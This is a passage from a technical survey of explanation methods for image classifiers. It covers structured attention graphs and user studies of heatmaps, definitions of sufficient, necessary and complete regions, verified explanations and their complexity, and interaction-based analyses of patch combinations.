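The questions in the study closely resembled the information in the graphs. A SAG lists the network's confidence for pictures with most patches hidden, and the students had to compare two pictures with patches hidden. The exact pictures were new, but a student could often find a good answer by matching patches, without thinking about what the patches showed.

In the six-patch example, suppose one copy shows $a$, $b$ and $d$, and the other shows $a$, $c$ and $d$. The first contains $ab$, which the graph lists at 0.55. The best match for the second is $ac$, at 0.35. The first copy therefore looks better, and its actual value was higher, at 0.80 compared with 0.62 for the second.

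The method can fail when patches from different MSEs reinforce each other. When one copy contains $a$, $b$ and $f$ and the other contains $a$, $d$ and $f$, the best matches in the graph are $ab$ at 0.55 for the first and $a$ at 0.30 for the second, so a student would choose the first copy. The actual values were 0.60 for the first and 0.65 for the second, because $a$ and $d$ reinforce each other. The student can't see this from the graph because no set in it contains both patches.

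The test questions resemble what the graph displays, but it is reasonable to give this information directly to people who want to know what happens when something covers part of a bus. Correct answers are weaker evidence that people have learned how the network recognises buses in general. Researchers could test that by asking the same people about a new photograph for which they have no graph.

A study of a very similar task suggests how much the direct information matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a different square area hidden, and asked which copy would more strongly activate one unit inside a convolutional network. To help them decide, people saw up to nine other images that strongly activated the same unit, some of them photographs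 and others synthetic images that a program had optimised for this purpose.

People were right about 60% of the time without help and 66% to 67% of the time with it, whichever kind of picture they saw. The unaided accuracy is close to the 57% in the SAG study, but the improvement is much smaller than the 29 points that Li reports for SAGs. The studies also differ in that this one concerned a single internal unit and the SAG study concerned a classification. Even so, the smaller improvement suggests that much of the advantage of SAGs comes from showing the results of masking the same photograph.

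The choice of photographs also matters. Li describes the task as predicting the network's behaviour on images with multiple explanations, and by his count only about 30% of ImageNet images have more than one MSE. A single heatmap should do worst on these images. On the rest, SAGs might have a smaller advantage, or mainly provide confidence values for parts of a single MSE.

The study also used only ten photographs. The p-values are evidence that the difference didn't come from chance differences between students, but they are little evidence that it would hold for other photographs. All the participants were engineering students, who may find a graph with percentages easier to read than most people would.

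Li acknowledges that studies in general use few images, because people can concentrate on only a limited number of questions, and that this raises doubts about whether researchers have picked images on which their method does well. He recommends running a series of studies of increasing size, as in drug trials, and publishing the failures too. He also suggests testing people on several networks of different accuracy, because people who recognise the object themselves can appear to predict an accurate network's output very well.

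### What people learn from heatmaps in other studies

Heatmaps did poorly in the SAG study, but they may still help people predict what a network will do in other settings. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 participants recruited online, to test whether people could learn a network's general rule from explanations and apply it to new pictures.

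Each participant first studied five pictures with the network's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. The participant then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without seeing any heatmaps, and went through this sequence three times. Colin and colleagues measured the benefit of an explanation method by comparing people who had seen $K$ examples with heatmaps and people who had seen the same examples without:

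$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person trained with heatmaps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person trained without them. A value above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of by the animal. In the second, a network distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which is hard for people without training. The third used two species of fox that a network trained on ImageNet often confused. Participants saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, so they could not succeed just by recognising the fox. The table combines the results of all three sessions.

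| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly on the first task. In the final session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the network's answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had trained without heatmaps. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

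Grad-CAM's success with huskies and wolves makes sense, because the location of the highlighted region is enough to show that a network relies on the background. Colin and colleagues found that the highlighted regions looked very similar for the two fox species. A heatmap can show that a network used an animal's ears, but not whether it responded to their shape, colour or size. Methods with better automatic scores for faithfulness were no more useful to people.

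SAGs probably share this limitation. A graph for one of the foxes might show that the ears and muzzle together are enough for the network's answer but the ears alone are not. The reader would still not know what the network detected in those regions. The study of SAGs did not test this, because its questions were only about which parts of a picture to hide.

Colin and colleagues criticise two features of earlier experiments that the SAG study shares. First, the explanation stays visible during the test, so an explanation that simply gave away the network's answer would get a perfect score. Second, people answer the same questions first without and then with the explanation, so they may improve through practice. Practice cannot explain why SAGs did better than heatmaps, since all three groups answered the questions in the same order, but it could have contributed to the rise from 57% to 86%.

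Later evidence is similarly mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images. Of the 47 that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit, 30% found worse performance with heatmaps and 70% found no effect. The percentages total more than 100% because one study can report different results for different conditions. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

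Heatmaps helped people most consistently when the task was to find biases, such as a network's reliance on the background. No study found that heatmaps helped people predict the network's answer under all conditions. Heatmaps could also make people more likely to accept wrong answers. This included doctors, who then diagnosed disease in healthy patients.

Müller includes the SAG study among 25 that compared ordinary heatmaps with extended versions or other types of explanation. Heatmaps did worse in 76% of them. But she cautions that researchers often design such studies to show the advantages of their new method, not to compare methods neutrally. Her caution seems justified for the SAG study, given the choice of images and the similarity between the graphs and the questions.

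Müller's review also covers *LIMEtree* (2020), another method that organises image regions in a tree. It divides a picture into segments, hides different combinations of them and fits a decision tree to the network's outputs for several classes at once. In one example, a network classified a photograph of a dog with a ball as "tennis ball" with 99.6% confidence. When the segment with the ball was hidden, it chose "golden retriever" with 98% confidence. The tree also shows what would have to change for the network to give a particular answer. According to Müller, people judged the influence of image regions better with this kind of tree than with simple maps.

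SAGs and LIMEtree both show how the output changes for combinations of regions, and both helped people in studies, which makes it more plausible that this information is useful. But the researchers who developed each method also ran its study, and they used tasks that favored the information it provides.

### Predictions and opinions

Some researchers still ask people whether they like an explanation instead of testing what they can do with it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated heatmaps from one to five on whether they gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they inspired trust in it, but did not have to predict anything. Such ratings may help compare designs, but Li reports that simple heatmaps in his group's studies often increased trust without improving people's predictions of the network's output, and sometimes made the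 predictions worse.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) directly tests whether participants can predict a network's choice of class, using an explanation method for vision transformers that recognise birds from their parts. A prediction counts as successful if the participant chooses the same class as the network, even if the network is wrong. The study separately records whether the participant chose the true class. The distinction matters because someone who knows birds well may identify every one correctly and still fail to predict the network's errors.

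Participants also rated their confidence on a four-point scale, with a mean of 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones. As in the SAG study, they had some sense of when they were right. Testing whether the explanation gave them that sense would require a comparison with people who had no explanation or a different one.

Larger studies would answer many of these questions, but they are expensive. Some researchers now use language models instead of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these models can bypass the explanations. If a language model can work out the classifier's answer from the input alone, its success does not show that the explanation would help a person.

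## Stricter definitions: top label, necessity and completeness

Structured attention graphs depend on the definition of an MSE, which requires a region to keep 90% of the original confidence. Chockler and colleagues object that a region can pass this test even if the classifier ranks another class first, and they propose a different test.

### Confidence and the top label

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a goldfinch with a confidence of 0.40. A region then passes if its goldfinch confidence is at least 0.36. A region that scores 0.37 for "goldfinch" and 0.50 for "house finch" therefore passes, even though the network would classify that region on its own as a house finch.

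This can happen only when the network was fairly unsure of its original answer. Probabilities add up to 1, so a class with more than 0.5 always ranks first. If the original confidence is above about 0.56, 90% of it is more than 0.5, so every region that passes also keeps the original top label. Correct answers can fall below this limit, though. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph that ResNet-50 correctly classifies as a ladybug with a confidence of only 0.46.

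Chockler and colleagues instead require the region to have the same top label as the full image, meaning the class with the highest confidence. If $N$ is the set of visible pixels, the condition is

$$\arg\max_k f_k(N) = \arg\max_k f_k(I)$$

and no smaller set inside $N$ may satisfy it.

The top-label test has the opposite weakness. With 1,000 classes, one class can rank first with a confidence barely above 0.001. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet-50 classified a photograph as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A very small region on its own received the same label, but with a confidence of 0.04, about 7% of the original. It would be odd to call this region the basis of the original classification when it accounts for so little of the confidence.

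Requiring an explanation to keep both the top label and enough of the confidence removes both problems. Kelly and Chockler call an explanation δ-confident if it keeps the top label with at least δ times the original confidence. At δ = 0.9, this amounts to an MSE that must also keep the top label.

### Ranking pixels by responsibility

MultEX, the program that Chockler and colleagues wrote to find several explanations, starts from a ranking of pixels by another program, ReX. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, base this ranking on responsibility. A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it:

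$$r_i = \frac{1}{\min\{|N| : N \text{ is an explanation and } i \in N\}}$$

A pixel that belongs to no explanation has a responsibility of 0.

The six-patch picture from the search example has three MSEs: $abc$, $de$ and $cf$. If these are also its explanations under the top-label test, patches $a$ and $b$ have responsibility ⅓ and the other four have ½. Patch $c$ is in both $abc$ and $cf$, and the smaller one determines its responsibility.

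Responsibility distinguishes classifier A, where either patch is enough and each has a responsibility of 1, from classifier B, where both patches are needed and each has a responsibility of ½. But it is still a single score per location, so it cannot replace a list of regions. For example, classifiers D and E pair up the heads and tails of two birds differently, yet every patch has a responsibility of ½ in both.

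Exact responsibilities would require testing every subset of the pixels, so ReX approximates them. It cuts the picture at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on the 14 combinations that show some of them but not all. If two rectangles together keep the label and neither does so alone, each gets ½. ReX then cuts these rectangles into smaller ones and repeats the test, keeping one rectangle fully visible while it refines the other. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility. (The paper's pseudocode gives a formula based on the number of hidden rectangles, which does not match the definition, but its worked example does.)

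The result depends on where the cuts fall, so ReX averages 20 rounds with different random cuts. To extract an explanation, it starts from a blank picture and adds pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier gives the original label again.

The averaged map can favour one explanation over another. For a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the early maps had peaks on both sides of the person. After 100 rounds, the peak at the bus's rear tyre dominated, although the other was still there. One reason may be that ReX by default refines only the smallest successful combination at each stage.

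### Searching with MultEX

MultEX looks for separate peaks in the responsibility map:

1. It places a circular "searchlight" at a random position and shows the classifier only the pixels inside.
2. If the original label does not appear, it enlarges the circle several times. If that fails too, it restores the original size and moves the circle towards pixels with higher average responsibility.
3. Once the label appears, it trims the region. It blanks the picture and adds the circle's pixels back in order of responsibility until the label returns.
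4. After repeating this with several searchlights, it keeps the largest group of regions whose overlap stays within a chosen limit. If several groups are equally large, it takes the one that covers the smallest area.

For two regions $X$ and $Y$, the overlap measure is the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

$$\frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

The overlap is 0 for regions that share no pixels and 1 for identical regions. Two regions of 100 pixels each that share 20 pixels have an overlap of 0.2.

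Trimming always ends with a sufficient region because the full circle was sufficient. That region may not be minimal, because MultEX does not recheck whether the pixels it added early are still needed. The beam search likewise returned $ade$ although $de$ was enough.

The circles also favour compact regions, since a region in two pieces needs a circle large enough to cover both. Chockler and colleagues report one preliminary success with a two-piece region, in the photograph of the partly hidden bus. In the same photograph, the search of Shitole and colleagues found no two-piece region and included the person's shoulder.

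Some images have too many explanations for any program to list. Sperner's theorem limits the number of MSEs here too. With five patches the maximum is 10, which a classifier reaches if it accepts any two patches. For the 50,176 pixels of a standard input, the maximum has about 15,000 digits. Even with a complete list, choosing the largest group of explanations with limited overlap is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. MultEX looks for ten explanations by default.

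### The two searches compared

Chockler and colleagues ran MultEX and Shitole and colleagues' search on the same images. Both methods had to find non-overlapping regions that kept 90% of the original confidence, but MultEX's regions also had to keep the top label. The table gives the share of images with more than one explanation, calculated from the published counts. Pascal VOC and ECSSD are smaller photograph collections, and ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer.

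| Network and images | MultEX | Search of Shitole and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 48% | 30% |
| ResNet-50, Pascal VOC | 36% | 21% |
| ResNet-50, ECSSD | 45% | 27% |
| ConvNeXt-Large, ImageNet | 13% | 28% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 5% | 10% |

On ResNet-50, MultEX found multiple explanations for an image more often than the other search did, even though its test was stricter. It is not tied to a 7 by 7 grid, and its regions covered about 8% of the picture on average, compared with 14% for the other search. Smaller regions leave more room for others. MultEX's advantage was mostly in images with two or three explanations. It found five or more for 31 of the 3,923 ImageNet images, but the other search found that many for 84.

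The result was reversed on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Chockler and colleagues write that the other networks follow the same pattern as ResNet-50, but the tables in their appendix contradict this at the 0.9 threshold.

The top-label condition explains little of these differences. On ResNet-50, the older search's output had the right top label for 94% of the ImageNet images. The paper reports only one label position per image, although the search found about 5,900 regions, so the share among all regions could differ. On ConvNeXt, the share was 99%. Only 32 images had the wrong label, while the older search found several explanations for 596 more images than MultEX.

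Both programs miss some explanations, so their counts are best read as minimums. For ResNet-50, the share of ImageNet images with several separate sufficient regions is therefore probably closer to half than to the 30% found on the coarse grid. That estimate does not carry over to other networks; on VGG19, the older search found more than one region for only 17% of the images. The finer regions also call for some caution, because a network's response to a small patch of pixels on a blank background may be a poor guide to how it uses the same pixels in a photograph.

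### The complaint about low thresholds

By default, MultEX requires only the top label, with no minimum confidence. To match this, Chockler and colleagues also ran the older search with its threshold lowered from 0.9 to 0.01. Its output then had the right top label for only 2% of the ImageNet images. In one case, the class that a region was supposed to explain ranked 831st of 1,000. Chockler and colleagues describe the output as close to noise.

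This is weak evidence about the method as Shitole and colleagues proposed it. They define a region as sufficient if the classifier's confidence on it reaches a set fraction of the original confidence. If the original confidence is 0.46, a threshold of 0.01 accepts any region with a confidence of at least 0.0046, which hardly tests sufficiency. A fairer comparison would have replaced the threshold with the top-label test and left the rest of the search unchanged.

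The low-threshold runs show that a confidence ratio is a safe definition only when the threshold is high. On VGG19, just 20% of the regions found at a threshold of 0.1 had the right top label. Anyone who lowers the threshold to find more explanations should therefore also check the label.

### Necessary and complete regions

A region is sufficient if the classifier gives the same top label when everything else is hidden. Kelly and Chockler also define a necessary region, which is a minimal set of pixels whose removal from the full image changes the top label. A complete region is a minimal set of pixels that meets both conditions, so the classifier gives the same top label when it sees only those pixels and a different one when they are removed.

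The invented classifiers from earlier show how the three kinds of region differ:

| Classifier | Sufficient regions | Necessary regions | Complete regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (either of two patches) | each patch | both patches together | both patches together |
| B (both patches) | both patches together | each patch | both patches together |
| D (head and tail of the same bird) | the left bird; the right bird | one patch from each bird | any three patches |
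| E (both heads or both tails) | the heads; the tails | one head and one tail | any three patches |

The lists of sufficient regions and the lists of necessary regions each distinguish all these classifiers. Complete regions do not distinguish A from B or D from E. They are good for marking everything that matters in one region, but they merge the alternatives, much as a single heatmap does.

A monotone classifier never loses the right answer when more of the picture becomes visible. For such a classifier, every necessary region shares at least one pixel with every sufficient region. If a necessary region $N$ and a sufficient region $S$ shared no pixels, hiding $N$ from the full picture would leave all of $S$ visible. Since $S$ alone is enough and additional pixels do no harm, the label would stay the same. But hiding $N$ changes the label by definition, so the two regions must overlap.

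Hiding parts of an image therefore changes a monotone classifier's answer only if it damages every sufficient region. If the image has three separate sufficient regions, hiding two of them completely is not enough. This is why the school bus remained recognisable after a sufficient patch was removed. In a similar case from the ReX paper by Chockler and colleagues, a photograph of a starfish had four separate explanations, and the classifier's confidence fell slowly as pixels were removed in order of responsibility.

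It also follows that any two complete regions of a monotone classifier overlap, because each contains a sufficient region and a necessary one. Finding separate alternatives therefore requires searching for sufficient regions.

### A ladybug that becomes a newt

Real image classifiers are not always monotone. Kelly and Chockler found a small part of the ladybug photograph that ResNet-50 classified as a ladybug on its own. After they added a few more pixels from the same photograph, the answer changed to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, it was "ladybug" again. (The paper gives the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another.)

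In this photograph, a necessary region and a sufficient region can have no pixels in common. Let $S$ be the small ladybug region, which is sufficient, and let $X$ be the added pixels. Hiding everything except $S$ and $X$ changes the answer from "ladybug" to "eft", so the hidden part contains a necessary region, which does not overlap $S$.

One example does not show how often labels switch back and forth, and a few pixels on a blank background may be an extreme case. Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on collections of photographs, and their results suggest that confidence, at least, often falls as more of the picture appears. They used the insertion test and divided each score by the network's confidence on the full image, so the result can exceed 1 only if confidence is higher at some stage than on the full image. ReX's mean score for ResNet-50 on ImageNet was 1.11, though a few images with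 low original confidence could have raised it. The means for ConvNeXt (0.88) and the vision transformer (0.69) were lower, but confidence on some images could still have been higher at an earlier stage than on the full image.

Removing one patch at a time reliably confirms that an MSE is minimal only if the classifier is monotone. Testing every smaller set is impossible for explanations made up of thousands of pixels, so explanations from programs such as ReX can be described only as approximately minimal.

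### How large the regions are

Any heatmap gives an order for adding pixels until the top label returns. Chockler and colleagues used this procedure to compare ReX with other methods, including LIME, which hides combinations of image segments and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. The table shows the mean percentage of an ImageNet picture needed to restore the label.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Large | ViT-B/32 |
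|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |

ReX produced the smallest regions on all three networks, but its ranking is designed to find small sufficient regions, while Grad-CAM and RISE measure other kinds of importance. The paper's reported average of 3% to 5% of the image for ReX explanations also leaves out the vision transformer, where they were several times larger. ReX took about 6 seconds per image, including extraction, and Grad-CAM took about 4.

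Kelly and Chockler ran a similar comparison on ResNet-50, MobileNet and Swin-T, a small Swin transformer. Averaged over these networks and three image collections, the sufficient regions found with ReX covered about 4% of the picture, and those found with LIME covered 14%. Grad-CAM's regions averaged about 5% on ResNet-50 but 61% on Swin-T. Grad-CAM starts from the feature maps of a convolutional network. It also did poorly on the small vision transformer that Jia and colleagues tested on wafer maps.

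The methods differed much less in a more demanding test. Kelly and Chockler call a complete region 1-complete if it also reproduces the full image's confidence (in practice, to four decimal places). These regions covered about 53% of the picture with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM, whereas a few per cent of the pixels are often enough to reproduce the label alone.

For the washbasin photograph, the classifier's confidence was 0.757 on the complete region and 0.6 on the full image. Adding enough pixels to bring confidence down to exactly 0.6 expanded the region to 82% of the image. The classifier also answered "washbasin" when shown only the added pixels, so evidence that supports a class by itself can lower confidence in that class when combined with other evidence.

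Researchers can also check what the classifier predicts after the complete region is removed. Without that region, the washbasin photograph was classified as "toilet seat" and the ladybug photograph as "leaf beetle". When a region around the muzzle of a colobus monkey was removed, the prediction changed to "guenon", another monkey. The network seems to have relied on the muzzle to tell which monkey it was, while the rest of the image was enough to identify it as some kind of monkey, which a sufficient region alone would not show.

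Complete regions have been useful in medical imaging. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding small changes that make a classifier label a healthy-looking scan as diseased. The method finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased and takes the pixel values from that scan's sufficient or complete region. It then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy-looking scan towards those values until the label changes. On brain scans, the version with complete regions succeeded for 85% of images within a fairly strict limit on visible change, a higher rate than the version with sufficient regions or either of two methods based on image generators.

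Kelly and colleagues also say that multiple explanations do not occur in their two collections, one of brain scans and one of photographs of skin lesions, but they don't describe how they checked this. If they are right, a single region may be an adequate explanation for many medical images, where the evidence often lies in one place.

### Explanations that hold for every filling

All the regions so far depend on a baseline, which in ReX is zero for every hidden pixel. Logic-based explanations remove this dependence by requiring the answer to stay the same whatever the hidden pixels contain. Researchers also call them abductive explanations. With $x_S$ for the original pixels in region $S$ and $z$ for any values of the others, the condition is

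$$f(x_S;\, z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \in B$$

where $f$ here stands for the top label and $B$ is the set of permitted fillings. No smaller region inside $S$ may satisfy it.

This condition is monotone even when the classifier is not. Adding a pixel to $S$ fixes that pixel's value, which can only rule out fillings that might violate the condition. The ladybug region would fail because one filling contains the pixels that change the classification to newt.

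If $B$ contains every possible filling, the requirement is very strict for photographs. A region showing a goldfinch's head would have to produce "goldfinch" even if the rest of the picture showed a large cat, so the explanation might have to include most of the image. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical version that lets each pixel outside $S$ change from its original value by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also uses this version.

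With a small $\epsilon$, however, the guarantee covers only slight changes to the rest of the picture, not hiding it. If no such change to any pixels can alter the answer, the explanation is empty, because no pixels need to stay fixed. An MSE for the same picture would still contain the patches that are enough on their own. A verified explanation of this kind shows which pixels, when held fixed, prevent small changes elsewhere from altering the answer. It does not show which parts of the object the classifier needs to see.

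Kelly and Chockler prove that their definition is equivalent to the logic-based one if the region has to work for all possible fillings. They present this in their abstract as a general equivalence between the two kinds of explanation. But their experiments use a single filling, so the regions that ReX returns are not guaranteed to work for all fillings.

### How hard the problem is

The papers on these definitions disagree about how hard it is to check an explanation. For a single baseline, one run of the classifier shows whether a region keeps the label. It is harder to show that no smaller region inside it also keeps the label. Finding one such smaller region would disprove this, and one more run would confirm the finding. Problems where short evidence of this kind can prove a "no" answer are in the class co-NP, and those where it can prove a "yes" answer are in NP.

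In the MultEX paper, Chockler and colleagues call the problem DP-complete, which would make it one of the hardest problems in DP, a larger class whose problems combine an NP condition with a co-NP condition. They took the result from general causal models, where variables influence one another and showing that something is a cause can require searching for the right values of other variables. Pixels do not influence one another (covering a cat's ear does not change the pixels of its eye), so this search is unnecessary. The 2026 ReX paper therefore proves that the problem is co-NP-complete. Both results could be right only if NP and co-NP were the same class, which most researchers doubt, so the later result should replace the earlier one.

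Kelly and Chockler extend the co-NP result to explanations that must work for several fillings. Their proof assumes that a program can quickly check a smaller region against all the required fillings, which is true for a short list but not for the set of all possible fillings. Logic-based explanations seem to fit DP better, because they combine two kinds of condition. The region must be sufficient, which is a co-NP condition because one bad filling disproves it. Each pixel must also be needed, which is an NP condition because proving it takes a bad filling for every pixel removed.

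In practice, the size of the problem matters more than the differences. A region of ten patches with one baseline has few enough subsets to test them all in seconds. A guarantee for every filling covers infinitely many pictures if pixel values are continuous, so they can't be tested one by one.

### What verification can prove in 2026

Verification programs can cover infinitely many inputs by calculating limits on a network's output. The standard method starts with every pixel fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, a verifier tries to prove that no permitted change to the released pixels can alter the network's answer. The pixel stays free if the proof succeeds, and becomes part of the explanation if the verifier finds a change that alters the answer.

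The explanation depends on the order in which the method releases pixels. Suppose a classifier's answer stays the same as long as its score drops by less than 7, and changing four pixels can lower the score by up to 5, 2, 2 and 2. If the method releases the pixel worth 5 first, it cannot release any of the others, and the explanation contains three pixels. If it releases the other three first, they lower the score by at most 6, and the explanation contains only the pixel worth 5. Both explanations are minimal, but only the second is the smallest possible. According to Bassan and colleagues, the number of verification queries needed to find the smallest can grow exponentially with the number of features, and each query is NP-hard.

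In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) speed up the search by releasing many pixels at once. Two pixels may each be harmless alone but change the answer together, so their program calculates a limit on the group's combined effect before releasing it. They tested it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) or traffic signs (GTSRB), with pixels allowed to change by at most 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the signs. The table compares the older program VeriX+ with a combination of FAME and VeriX+.

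| Network | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds | Combined: pixels | Combined: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 14 | 224 | 14 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 57 | 114 | 34 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56 | 333 | 9 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185 | 322 | 138 |

An MNIST picture has only 784 pixels, so the combined method still had to keep about 14% to 29% of them fixed. Boumazouza and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently smaller, but the explanations for the fully connected traffic-sign network were larger. They also produced the first formal explanations for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. Exact methods cannot handle that network, so some pixels in its explanations may be unnecessary.

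For larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time before it can prove anything. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) shows an MNIST digit for which the standard explanation covers much of the picture, because it includes every pixel the verifier could not resolve. The paper's program, FaVeX, reports these pixels separately from those for which the verifier found a change that alters the network's answer. In the MNIST example, the pixels with such a change formed a small group that showed how the digit could turn into another one.

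FaVeX lets unresolved pixels keep varying during later checks, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the answer. On a small network with nine inputs, the standard method returned inputs 6, 7 and 9, although the verifier had timed out on 7 and 9. FaVeX marked only input 7 as unresolved and found changes that alter the answer for 6, 8 and 9. Its explanation was larger but more informative.

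The MNIST network in De Palma and colleagues' example has about 230,000 ReLUs, units that set negative values to zero, and comes from research on training networks to be easier to verify. VGG-16 has about 13.5 million ReLUs and was trained in the ordinary way. As of 2026, verification can therefore guarantee explanations for small or specially trained networks under limited changes, but not for the goldfinch or the school bus with the rest of the photograph hidden.

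Some network designs make proofs much easier. A neural additive model scores each input with a separate small network and adds up the scores. Since the inputs do not interact, a program can work out how far each one could lower the total, then fix the inputs with the largest effects first until the rest cannot change the answer. Bassan and colleagues prove that this finds the smallest explanation and that, after some preparation for each input, the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. However, a model that scored every pixel separately could not recognise a bird, because that depends on how pixels combine.

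## Separating evidence by interaction or by concept

Researchers can measure how patches combine by comparing a classifier's output for several patches with its outputs for fewer of them. With $v(S)$ for the output when only the patches in $S$ are visible, the interaction between two patches is

$$I(\{1,2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The score is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ for classifier A, which accepts either of two patches. It is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for B, which needs both, and 0 for C, whose output rises by ½ with each patch. The score therefore distinguishes B from C, which have the same MSE.

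Unlike a list of MSEs, interactions can represent evidence against a class, such as the cat that lowers confidence in "goldfinch". If the output is 1 for the goldfinch alone, 0 for the cat alone, and 0.6 for both, the interaction is $0.6 - 1 - 0 + 0 = -0.4$. A negative score can mean either that two patches are alternatives or that one counts against the other. The single-patch outputs distinguish these cases, because each alternative raises the output on its own and the cat does not.

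### From pairs to larger sets

For a set $T$ of any size, the interaction is

$$I_{\text{and}}(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

The output for any masked picture is then the sum of the interactions of all sets fully visible in it. For classifier D, which needs the head and tail of the same bird, each bird's pair of patches has an interaction of 1, and all four patches together have −1. With everything visible, the sum is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. For E, the two heads have an interaction of 1, and so do the two tails.

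The number of terms grows very quickly. A grid of 49 patches has 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples, and a full analysis needs the classifier's output for every possible set of patches. This is practical only when the image is divided into a few larger regions. Ten regions, for example, require 1,024 runs.

Alternatives make the list especially long. If any one of ten patches is enough, all 1,023 non-empty sets have an interaction of 1 or −1. A second kind of score describes the same behaviour with a single term:

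$$I_{\text{or}}(T) = -\sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(N \setminus L)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all patches. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this is the first formula with the visible and hidden patches swapped. For A, the OR interaction is 1 for the pair and 0 for each single patch.

However, the same classifier can be written in either form. B can be written as one AND term or as the sum of its two patches minus an OR term. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) describes a method by Li and Zhang that chooses between such forms. It splits the output into an AND part and an OR part and adjusts the split to minimize the sum of the interactions' absolute values. An "OR" in the result is therefore part of the description of the network's outputs with the smallest sum, and the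 network may not contain a mechanism that works like an OR.

### Describing a network with a few interactions

*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) argues that a few interactions are enough to match a network's output on all $2^n$ masked versions of an input with $n$ parts, because nearly all the others are close to zero. The mathematical support for this depends on three conditions, which *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) sets out. The network must have no interactions among extremely many parts. Its average output must rise as more parts become visible. And the average must not fall too steeply as parts are hidden: for some constant $p$, the averages $\bar{u}$ with $k'$ and $k$ visible parts, where $k' \le k$, must satisfy

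$$\bar{u}^{(k')} \ge \left(\frac{k'}{k}\right)^{p} \bar{u}^{(k)}$$

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) relies on the same conditions for language models.

These conditions concern averages, so one reversal, such as the ladybug briefly being classified as a newt, does not violate them. The classifier that accepts any picture with at least 24 green patches does violate them, because on an entirely green picture its average output jumps from 0 with 23 visible patches to 1 with 24. Each of its 63 trillion MSEs also has an AND interaction of 1, so no short list of AND terms describes it. For a real classifier and photograph, one has to test whether a short list exists. Even a small share of the possible terms may be hard to read. Ten regions form 1,024 possible sets, and 5% of those is about 50 interactions.

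The scores are also sensitive to small errors. An interaction among ten regions adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so errors of 0.01 in each could in the worst case add up to about 10. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) acknowledges that small noise can greatly change the interactions, especially those among many parts. It counts important interactions only among AND terms, and only after removing estimated noise. The counts may be low partly because of that removal.

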